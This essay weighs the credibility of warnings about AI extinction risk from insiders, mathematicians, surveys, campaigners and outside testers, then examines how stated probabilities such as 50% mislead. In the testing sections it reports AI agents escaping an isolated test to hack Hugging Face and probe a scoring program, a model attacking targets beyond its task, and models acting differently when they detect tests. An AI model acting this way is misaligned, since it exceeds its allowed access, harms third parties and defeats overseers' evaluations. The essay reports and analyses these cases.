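Listeners who discount AI companies' warnings about danger can check whether people with no product to sell say the same. Employees, university scientists, campaigners and outside testers have all warned about AI. They know different things and have different reasons to speak, so a good objection to one group's warnings may not apply to another's.

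### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a large amount of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that some who spoke carefully to the press admitted their fear in private.

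He blamed OpenAI and Anthropic for different things. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his view that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic had internalized them, but were racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He had moved to Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety, according to *“They're gambling with our lives”*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24.

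Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads its Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what their builders intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. In a follow-up he called the risk from current models "low", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. His worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until they far exceed their makers.

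Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Joe Benton, also a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure, as Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports.

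Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the listings. She then pleaded with investors not to put money into a company with such values.

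Hall's remarks conflict, because a post that leads a prominent adviser to warn investors off is unlikely to help sell shares. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, argued that the warnings encouraged politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. Altman soon said that OpenAI would not list in 2026 and gave safety concerns as the main reason, according to *How a 27-year-old researcher's tweet delayed a trillion-dollar share offering* in the Israeli newspaper Globes. Globes acknowledged that OpenAI might have planned the delay anyway. Anthropic continued preparing to list.

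Commercial damage doesn't prove that nobody intended a marketing campaign, since campaigns can backfire. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is much harder to explain as marketing, because a company that sells itself as the careful one has nothing obvious to gain when its head of alignment says it doesn't know how to control what it is trying to build.

### What a warning costs an employee

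Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, but they give him little reason to exaggerate, because his post also accused OpenAI, and rules that slowed both companies would probably make those shares less valuable.

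An earlier case makes a useful comparison. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing put at risk shares he had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it. What such sacrifices reveal depends on the cheaper course that the person turned down:

| Messenger | What he gave up or risked | What he could have done instead |
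|---|---|---|
| Hinton, who left Google in 2023 | His job, though presumably not his shares | Stayed and spoken more carefully |
| Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 | Shares he had already earned | Signed, kept the shares and stayed quiet |
| Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026 | Shares due in two months | Waited two months and said the same thing |
| Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic | His standing there and the value of any shares | Agreed with Coxon without mentioning the missing plan |

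Kokotajlo's risk is the clearest signal, because all he could gain from it was the freedom to speak. Coxon could have had both the shares and that freedom by November if he had waited. Leaving early suggests that he thought the matter urgent, and someone who wanted only fame would have done better to wait. But he may also have lost patience with the job, so a listener can't tell how much of the sacrifice was for the warning.

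The risk Hubinger takes by speaking out is the hardest to measure. Amodei had said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", so an Anthropic employee who says that AI might kill everyone isn't contradicting his employer. Saying so would be riskier at a company whose leaders deny the danger. But Hubinger will still work at Anthropic next year, and his colleagues can correct him in public if he misdescribes their work.

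People who speak out also gain from it. Big Technology listed podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups critical of AI, though it added that such rewards don't invalidate the warnings. Self-interest is a fair objection in general but a weaker one against Coxon, who could not have counted on fame. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and that about 1 million people saw his post in two days. Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's post passed 100 million.

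That success is not evidence that Coxon was right. Lichtenberg attributes it partly to rising public anger about data centres since the spring, and partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, so they repeat it more, whether or not there is new evidence. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones.

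### What employees can and can't know

Coxon claimed both that his colleagues fear AI could kill everyone and that this could really happen. Employees are very well placed to report what their colleagues believe. Hubinger, Marks and Benton could each have denied that the fear was genuine, but all three confirmed it.

They did overstate how many people share it. Mesazhi's *Not all AI workers believe artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity*, an Albanian version of a BBC report, describes people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind answering the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the fears were exaggerated because they lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. The article doesn't count the sceptics, so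 it can't show whether they or the worried employees are more typical.

Employees know much less about the future. They see models before the public does, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. Reporters called him a whistleblower, but he offered a judgement, whereas a typical whistleblower reveals something that has already happened and that an investigator can check. Critics make a much better objection when they ask him for a mechanism and evidence than when they guess at his motives.

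Statistically, any single resignation is also weak evidence of serious danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 people work at the leading AI companies, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a dramatic public warning in a given year even if the danger is slight. The chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. Because such a resignation is almost certain whether the danger is slight or serious, news of one barely helps a listener judge which it is. A listener learns more from how many people agree, how senior they are and what they describe.

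Marks's remark about seniority could therefore be important, but the pattern has at least two possible explanations. Senior employees may worry more because they know more, or people who already feared AI may have founded Anthropic and promoted others who thought like them.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

In late July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, staff at all the major AI companies signed an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Ghaffary reported more than 1,000 signatories in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, and CBS News later reported more than 1,300.

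The request is more modest than Coxon's post. It is for the means to slow AI down later, not for an immediate pause. Like the 2023 statement, it gives no estimate of the chance of extinction.

Most people risked little by signing. Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, so a junior researcher at either company was agreeing with the company's leaders. A cynic might say that a controlled pace would benefit the companies already ahead. That would explain why executives signed better than why ordinary employees did, since employees might lose money if growth slowed before their company went public.

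The letter is good evidence that worry is common inside the companies and not limited to a few people who quit. But as with the 2023 statement, there were fewer independent judgements than signatures, and these signers had also just read about the same incident.

### Hinton after Google

Scientists outside the companies have fewer commercial ties, but they may also know less about the newest systems. Geoffrey Hinton's career illustrates this trade-off. When he left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. He had spent his life on the research that made these systems possible, and saying that it might end in disaster does not help that work's reputation. So his change of mind is better evidence than the same view from someone who had always feared AI.

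But Hinton has been outside the industry for more than three years. He can judge published research as well as anyone, while Hubinger can see how Anthropic's unreleased models behave. An audience that listens only to people without ties to the industry will mostly hear from people who see new systems later than employees do.

### Two letters from mathematicians

Mathematicians published two open letters about AI within a week in September 2026, one of them about extinction. The other followed OpenAI's claim on 8 September that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, complained that AI companies' race to solve such problems threatened the subject's real purpose, which is understanding (The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn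 AI race is threat to field*). Their letter had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

Tim Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who also holds a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objected that the letter treated solving problems only as a means to understanding. Many mathematicians, himself included, are drawn to the problems themselves, and he didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He also worried that the profession would split into bitter camps. He agreed that mathematics faces a crisis, and his decision not to sign did not signal confidence in AI companies.

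Gowers expected people to question his motives. He disclosed that he has contacts at OpenAI, gets some of its models a few days early and uses its professional versions free, but has never taken its money. He also runs a research group that tries to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and the success of OpenAI's very different methods has removed much of the reason for that work. His interests could therefore bias him for or against the company. The medallists have interests too, and an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times, *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, asked whether mathematicians were "talking their own book", meaning defending their own position. Timothy Nguyen, who predicted that the medallists' objections would "not age well", also has an interest, as a mathematician at Google DeepMind. But he argued that standards of proof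 have changed many times before, and a reader can check that against history without knowing who employs him.

On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, wrote to its president about the risk of extinction from AI. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), the Oxford mathematician Ben Green presented the letter as a reply to people who suspect hype. He argued that mathematicians can see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is worrying. The organisers excluded anyone with ties to the AI industry. This protected the signatories from accusations of a conflict of interest, but it also excluded one of the people best placed to judge. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, supports the letter but could not sign it because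 he has collaborated with AI companies.

The passages quoted in Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* set out an argument in steps:

1. AI systems now work at the level of top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject.
2. They are therefore probably about as strong in other technical fields, such as cybersecurity and the development of biological agents.
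3. They will probably improve as quickly in those fields as they have in mathematics.
4. So people must not dismiss the warnings of former AI company employees as hype.

The mathematicians provide independent evidence for the first step, because a geometer and a number theorist can each try a model on problems from their own research without having to trust OpenAI. They have no such advantage on the later steps. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so developers can train a model on an enormous number of attempts, while an experiment in biology may take weeks. Strength in mathematics is therefore better evidence about hacking, where a computer can also check whether an attack worked, than about biological weapons. On the danger of extinction, the mathematicians had no more to go on than the posts everyone else had read.

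Each signature is therefore separate evidence only to the extent that the signer reports something they found out for themselves. A letter also lists only the people who agreed to sign, and nobody knows how many Royal Society mathematicians saw this one and declined.

Even a public commitment to work on AI safety may reveal little about a person's estimate of the risk. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately gave up mathematical research for AI safety. He now works on it at OpenAI and has founded a separate non-profit, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*). Tsimerman also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, so he thought he was giving up less than it seemed.

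Gowers (2026) explained in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He reasoned that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than 8 million lives in expectation. Someone who accepts that calculation can support the work even if they think extinction is quite unlikely.

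### Surveys of researchers and the people who fund them

Unlike an open letter, a survey also records the answers of people who aren't worried, but somebody has to pay for it and choose the questions. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and half of them put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and regards AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

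Critics suspected that the funders' outlook had shaped the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to take the survey because many of the questions seemed to him to take a doomer's perspective. To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

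Grace replied that at least one survey ought to ask researchers about extinction. She had also written what she considered one of the best articles on the counterarguments, and she said her colleagues' views varied more than people think. She joked that she could "probably denounce EA [effective altruism] or something".

The funding is a reason to look for bias in the survey, but it doesn't show that there is any. Funders can influence the choice of questions, but they have no obvious way to make thousands of researchers give alarming answers. Dietterich's complaint about the questions is stronger, because anyone can read them and judge.

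The low response rate is a bigger problem. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, and only about 14% took part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that those who answered were more junior, or keener to have their voices heard. If everyone who didn't respond would have given an estimate below 5%, the share at 5% or above would fall from a half to about 7%. If they would all have given 5% or more, it would rise to 93%. The true share is surely much nearer the middle of that range, but the survey can't show exactly where.

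A team at University College London asked a different question and got a seemingly opposite answer. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam analysed 3,718 replies to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% who named malicious use. She concludes that researchers' fears are more immediate than the headlines suggest.

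The results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. AI Impacts asked every respondent about extinction, while the London team recorded it only when it came to mind first. Karanam counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and loss of human agency (1.0%) separately, so up to 8.4% of replies were about something close to the danger Hubinger describes. Her subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", claims too much, because people can have worries besides their greatest one.

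### Campaigners

Campaigners seldom have special training or access to unreleased systems, and they depend on donations and attention. Another warning from a group that exists to warn is very weak evidence, as in the earlier example of the group that nearly always warns.

A listener can examine an argument without trusting the person who makes it. Gowers had long avoided the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the most prominent campaigners against superintelligence. When he finally read it, he finished within a day and found it better than he had expected from the reviews. He remained unsure how large the risk is, but realised that some of his objections had standard replies he had never considered. The reasoning moved him, and he would have had the same reasons to change his mind if the book had been anonymous.

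Campaigners do not all want the public to fear the same thing. Pull the Plug, a British campaign group critical of AI, published a fierce attack on Coxon and Hubinger. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) called their warnings criti-hype and complained that journalists repeated round numbers without asking for evidence. Such critics want public attention for everyday harms such as copyright theft, and they compete for it with Soares and Yudkowsky.

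Ioan Marc Jones is right that few interviewers pressed Coxon for evidence, but he overclaims when he writes that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement and that none of the industry's warnings, including loss of control, has come true. Anthropic's August assessment reported "early signs of potential acceleration" in AI research, though it rated the risk of catastrophe as low. That is weak evidence from an interested party, but it is still evidence. And in July, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for a few days.

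### Outside testers

Outside testers can settle some of these disputes because they run the systems themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In April 2026 it found that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually capable at cybersecurity, which broadly agreed with Anthropic's announcement. In May its article *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that progress was ahead of the earlier trend.

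When a warning rests on a test of this kind, people have to trust the method rather than the motives of whoever gives the warning. The tester chooses a task, such as breaking into a simulated network, decides in advance what counts as success, runs the model many times and counts the successes. A sceptic can ask whether the task was realistic and whether a weaker model would have done as well.

AISI exists to find dangers, so it has more reason to publish alarming results than dull ones. Comparing models partly guards against this bias. In September AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, by tampering with software that others relied on. An earlier OpenAI model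 did so in 6.3%. A tester who wanted to make AI look dangerous might design a task that exaggerates every model's hacking skills, but this would not easily explain why Astra attacked such targets nearly five times as often as the earlier model.

An outside investigator can also correct a company's account of an accident. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and said they had been undergoing tests in an isolated environment. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing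 the answers.

Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* said that the tools had gone to fetch the answers, and accused OpenAI of presenting its own negligence as a frightening advance in capability. The article noted that, by OpenAI's own account, the company had disabled safeguards before the test and had not used routine monitoring that could have prevented the attack. METR's findings don't clear OpenAI of that charge, but they show that the agents coordinated on a large scale. The hack was therefore both a failure of basic security and a sign of what such systems can do.

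### What testing can't settle

Outside testers usually need a company's permission to test its models. CBS News reported that Anthropic had not shared a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States, including AISI. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* noted that this fitted poorly with the company's assurance that its models had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. The British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to soften their criticism, and accident investigators usually have to get the records from the company that had the accident.

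Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic could reduce this reliance, depending on who the evaluators are and what they are allowed to publish. Mesazhi reports that Anthropic plans to use evaluators from Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a date for letting evaluators in. More than 100 people who work in AI have signed a letter asking for such evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" of the companies.

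Tests also miss rare behavior. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs. It will pass a test of 100 runs without a fault about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). If customers run it a million times a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times a day. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score over 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

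A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Coxon told Axios that such detection was once science fiction but is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model is more careful when it detects signs of a test, a good result may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere.

Hubinger fears systems that don't exist yet, which can't be tested now. He called the risk from current models low, so he would expect them to pass many safety tests. Jones, who thinks the whole story is hype, would expect the same. The two would disagree about whether AI is starting to speed up its own development. Outsiders could measure that by giving research tasks to teams with and without the newest models, comparing how long the work takes, and repeating the comparison every few months. So far the public has mostly had to rely on the companies' own figures.

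## What a stated probability such as even odds means

A listener who trusts a messenger completely can still misunderstand the messenger's number. Suppose a respected researcher says there is a 50% chance (even odds, or 1 to 1) that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040. There are no past cases to count, so the figure is presumably her credence, or strength of belief. But she could have arrived at it in several ways, and she may have said "50%" without holding any particular credence.

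She may have weighed the evidence on both sides and found it about equal. Perhaps companies have regained control after every accident so far, but each accident took longer to stop than the last.

She may instead be averaging over experts who disagree. If half the specialists she respects say 10% and the other half say 90%, the average is 50%, although none of them believes it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed estimates of AI risk from people who take it seriously, ranging from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Yudkowsky. Counting Paul Christiano's 10–20% as 15% and Yudkowsky's figure as 90%, the six named individuals average about 33%. This is close to the forecaster Eli Lifland's 35% but more than 10 points away from everyone else's estimate. The average also combines answers to different questions, because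 one of the six, Holden Karnofsky, gave his 50% "on a somewhat related question".

Or she may have no idea, and say "50%" only because an interviewer wanted a number. Gowers wrote that he didn't know how worried to be, which conveys the same thing with less risk of misleading anyone.

She may also have told the interviewer that there is a 50% chance of catastrophe if companies build AI as capable as people, and whoever repeated the remark left out the condition. A listener who wants to challenge her needs to know which of these she meant, because there is little point in disputing the evidence if she had no evidence in mind.

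### People who say "fifty-fifty" when they don't know

In the 1990s researchers noticed that too many people answered exactly 50 in surveys about the chances of unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or from smoking. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies of this "blip". They compared questions that let people name any number with questions that offered a scale of answers, and the blip vanished when people had the scale. They concluded that some people had answered 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea.

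Interviews support this reading. *Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations* (Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2017) quotes an adolescent thinking aloud about the chance of catching HIV from sex: "It could; it could not. So, I guess it's up in the air". The adolescent settled on "a fifty-fifty chance".

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, studied what increases the excess of 50s in probability answers, using a large sample of adolescents and adults. People said 50 less often when asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when asked how likely one person was to suffer it. Children, less educated adults and people who were weaker with numbers said it more often, as did people in general when an event felt beyond their control. Human extinction is a single event that most people feel unable to control, so the public should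 often say 50 when asked about it without meaning a 50% chance. AI researchers are comfortable with numbers and should do this less, though they are probably not immune.

Later studies asked people directly what they had meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) had 1,020 people estimate their chance of living or dying in the next 10 years and say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. People who said they didn't know also gave estimates that were less closely related to their age and illnesses.

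A larger experiment suggests that a better answer format helps only modestly. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked 5,366 Dutch adults 18 questions about health and the weather. Some typed in a number, and others clicked on a line running from 0% to 100%. The share of answers at exactly 50% was 10 percentage points lower with the line. Much of that difference arose because clicks were recorded to two decimal places, so someone aiming for 50 might land on 50.37. After rounding to whole numbers, the difference was 4 percentage points. According to Bruine de Bruin and Carman, earlier comparisons suggested that people who would have said "fifty-fifty" pick any number when they see a scale. Their ignorance is then harder to spot because their answers no longer cluster at 50%.

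Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, estimated how many answers of 50% convey no information, using an American survey from 1999–2001 about investing $1,000 in shares. Respondents gave the lowest and highest amounts the investment might be worth in a year, then the percent chance that it would be worth more than certain sums. Someone who says the lowest possible value is $1,050 should be almost certain that it will exceed $1,000, so a 50% answer from that person can't reflect a settled belief. By this test, at least 65% of the 50s were uninformative. But 50s made up at most 70% of all uninformative answers, and most of the rest were other round numbers.

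Some people say 50% when they have no number in mind, and these answers distort averages. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff describe a national survey of about 3,500 Americans aged 15 and 16, whose mean estimate of their chance of dying within a year was 18%, when the true rate was below 0.1%. The median was about 10%, and a cluster of 50s pulled the mean above it. If a fifth of the teenagers had said 50% and the others had averaged 10%, for instance, the mean would have been 18%. The cluster explains only part of the error, since even the median was at least 100 times too high. An average of the public's estimates of the chance of extinction could be too high for the same reason, so pollsters should also publish the median and the share of people who said exactly 50%.

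Complete ignorance doesn't justify a probability of 50%. Someone with no idea what AI will do could divide the future into extinction and survival and give each 50%. They would have just as much reason to divide it into extinction, survival under the control of machines, and survival in freedom, and give each 33%.

A follow-up question can show that an answer of 50% is not a real estimate. When people in the US Health and Retirement Study give a 50% chance that shares will rise, interviewers ask whether they think a rise and a fall are about equally likely or are just unsure about the chances. An interviewer could ask an AI researcher the same question about a catastrophe, or ask for the probability by a different date. The teenagers' mean estimate of their chance of dying by age 20, about four years away, was 20%, hardly more than their estimate for dying within one year. A researcher who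 gives a 50% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and also 50% by 2100 either thinks almost all the danger falls before 2030 or is not really estimating.

### Resilience

Two people can both sincerely say 50% and still respond very differently to news. Imagine two researchers, Ada and Ben, who think AI systems are equally likely to remain tools that do what their training rewards or to develop goals of their own. Ada puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% if they remain tools and 95% if they develop goals, so her overall figure is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 95% = 50%. Ben thinks the danger depends instead on whether governments cooperate, and he puts it at 50% in either case.

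| What they learn | Ada's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| A study makes the "goals" account 80% likely | 77% | 50% |
| A study proves the "goals" account | 95% | 50% |
| A study proves the "tools" account | 5% | 50% |

The resilience of a probability is how little new evidence would change it. Ben's figure is perfectly resilient to studies of what AI systems are like, while Ada's is hardly resilient to them at all. Other kinds of evidence could still change Ben's figure. For example, a treaty between the United States and China could move it to 20% and leave Ada's unchanged.

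The difference matters to an official deciding whether to act now or find out more. Suppose a precaution costs 30 units and fully prevents a loss of 100. At 50% the expected loss without it is 50, so both researchers would pay for the precaution. Now suppose a free study could first prove which account is right. Ada thinks it is equally likely to lower her probability to 5% or raise it to 95%. At 5% she would skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of 5, and at 95% she would pay the 30. Her expected cost with the study is the average of the two, or 17.5, so the study is worth 12.5 units to her. An official who relies on Ada's 50% should therefore want the study first, if there is time, while one who relies on Ben's would gain nothing by waiting for it.

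When some experts say 10% and others say 90%, their average is like Ada's figure, because evidence about which group is right would change it a lot. A 50% from someone with no idea is usually even less resilient, and one persuasive article may shift it. At the Harvard event in March 2026, people who knew little about the argument beforehand raised their estimates far more often than people who knew it well, as we would expect if the newcomers had based their first answers on less evidence.

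Ada's 50% has low resilience, but it isn't vague, because she can state it exactly and knows exactly where each result would take her. Other people have no exact number to give. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) let Americans answer with a range when asked their chance of developing dementia late in life, and found that nearly half held imprecise probabilities. If such people have to name one number, it will sound more definite than their belief is.

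### Conditional estimates

A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another happens. An unconditional probability makes no such assumption, so it also allows for the chance that the other event never happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher sees an 80% chance that companies will build a superhuman AI system by 2040. If they do, she sees a 50% chance that people lose control of it, and if people lose control, a 50% chance that extinction follows. Assuming that AI could cause extinction in no other way, her unconditional probability of extinction from AI is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%.

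She could honestly give any of these answers in an interview:

| What she is asked for | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Loss of control, if companies build the system | 50% |
| Loss of control, overall | 40% |
| Extinction, if people lose control | 50% |
| Extinction, if companies build the system | 25% |
| Extinction, overall | 20% |

The forecaster gives even odds of losing control once the system exists, and even odds of extinction once control is lost. A reporter who writes that she sees even odds of extinction from AI repeats her number but drops the conditions, and so reports two and a half times her overall estimate of 20 percent.

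Splitting a forecast into steps can also make the estimate too low. Someone who describes a disaster in ten steps and gives each an 80% chance will get about 11% (0.8^10). That figure is too low if the disaster could happen without some of the steps or by another route. It is also too low if the forecaster chose each 80% without assuming that the earlier steps had already happened, since a company careless enough to lose control of its system is more likely than average to fail to regain it.

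An "if" can also introduce a number that nobody has put forward as an estimate. Gowers wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and made no big effort to reduce it. He added that 30% isn't an extreme position in some circles. He wasn't saying he held that position, but a careless writer could easily report that a Fields medallist fears a 30% risk.

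Precisely worded questions leave less room for this. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes a survey of public-health and technology experts in October 2005, when people feared a bird flu pandemic. The survey asked for the probability that the H5N1 virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years, and defined efficient spread as the ability to pass through at least two generations of human cases. With this definition, everyone knew which event an answer of 50% referred to, although the expert who gave it could still have been guessing.

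### Christiano's estimates of April 2023

Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on aligning language models before moving to the non-profit Alignment Research Center, discussed AI risk on the podcast Bankless in spring 2023. Fortune (2023) quoted him as seeing perhaps a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI systems reach human level. The full headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* ends "One of ChatGPT’s creators thinks there’s a 50% chance", with no mention of human-level systems. Yet Bankless itself summarized the same conversation as a 10–20% chance that misaligned AI leads to catastrophe.

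Christiano had not necessarily contradicted himself. Christiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, a post dated 27 April, wrote that people often ask him for the probability of a really bad outcome and that different versions of the question have different answers. He gave three:

| Outcome | Probability | How he divided it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
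| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly worsens its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

The podcast's 50-50 is close to his 46%, so by "doom" he probably meant an irreversibly worse future, in which many people could still be alive. The 10–20% is close to his 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build. A takeover, as he defined it, need not kill anyone or be objectively terrible, though he expected it to be pretty bad. He told readers that "most humans" meant more than half, so his figure for extinction over the same period can't have been above 20%. Anyone who took the headline to mean a 50% chance that everyone dies would have overstated his estimate by a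 factor of at least 2.5.

Readers also can't add Christiano's rows together. The probabilities of takeover and mass death sum to 42%, but that double-counts the 11% of cases in which both happen, so the probability of at least one is 31%. The remaining 54% on the last row isn't the probability of a good future either. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) turned the list into diagrams, and one of its readers pointed out that a dictator whom AI kept in power for a thousand years would be dreadful but not irreversible.

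Christiano's list gives a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly worsens its future within ten years of building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. He did not say when such AI would be built. If a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that companies will build it by 2040, then by his figure the chance that they do so and humanity irreversibly worsens its future within the next ten years is 0.6 × 46%, or about 28%.

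His estimates also allowed for people's efforts to prevent disaster. He told a reader that without any such effort, his 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build would be more like 50%. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80–90%, although he doubted that "no effort" was fully coherent. A campaigner who wanted an alarming figure could quote either this 50% or the one from the podcast, although the two are unrelated.

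Christiano called his figures best guesses and claimed very little precision for them. He wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without new evidence. That range is wider than the gap between his figures for takeover and for an irreversibly worse future. He added that only the 15% figure had much to do with his job, and he advised readers not to defer even to that.

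### Why 50% can mislead in both directions

A speaker can state a credence accurately and still lead listeners to overestimate the evidence for it. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that most of the probabilities people read come from rain forecasts, surgery statistics and polls, so when an expert at an AI company gives a figure, they assume that a well-understood procedure produced it. Valentine compares this with a financial adviser who says a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere. The argument relies on analogy and has no survey evidence behind it. But it doesn't require listeners to be foolish, since in most parts of life an expert's percentage does have data behind it.

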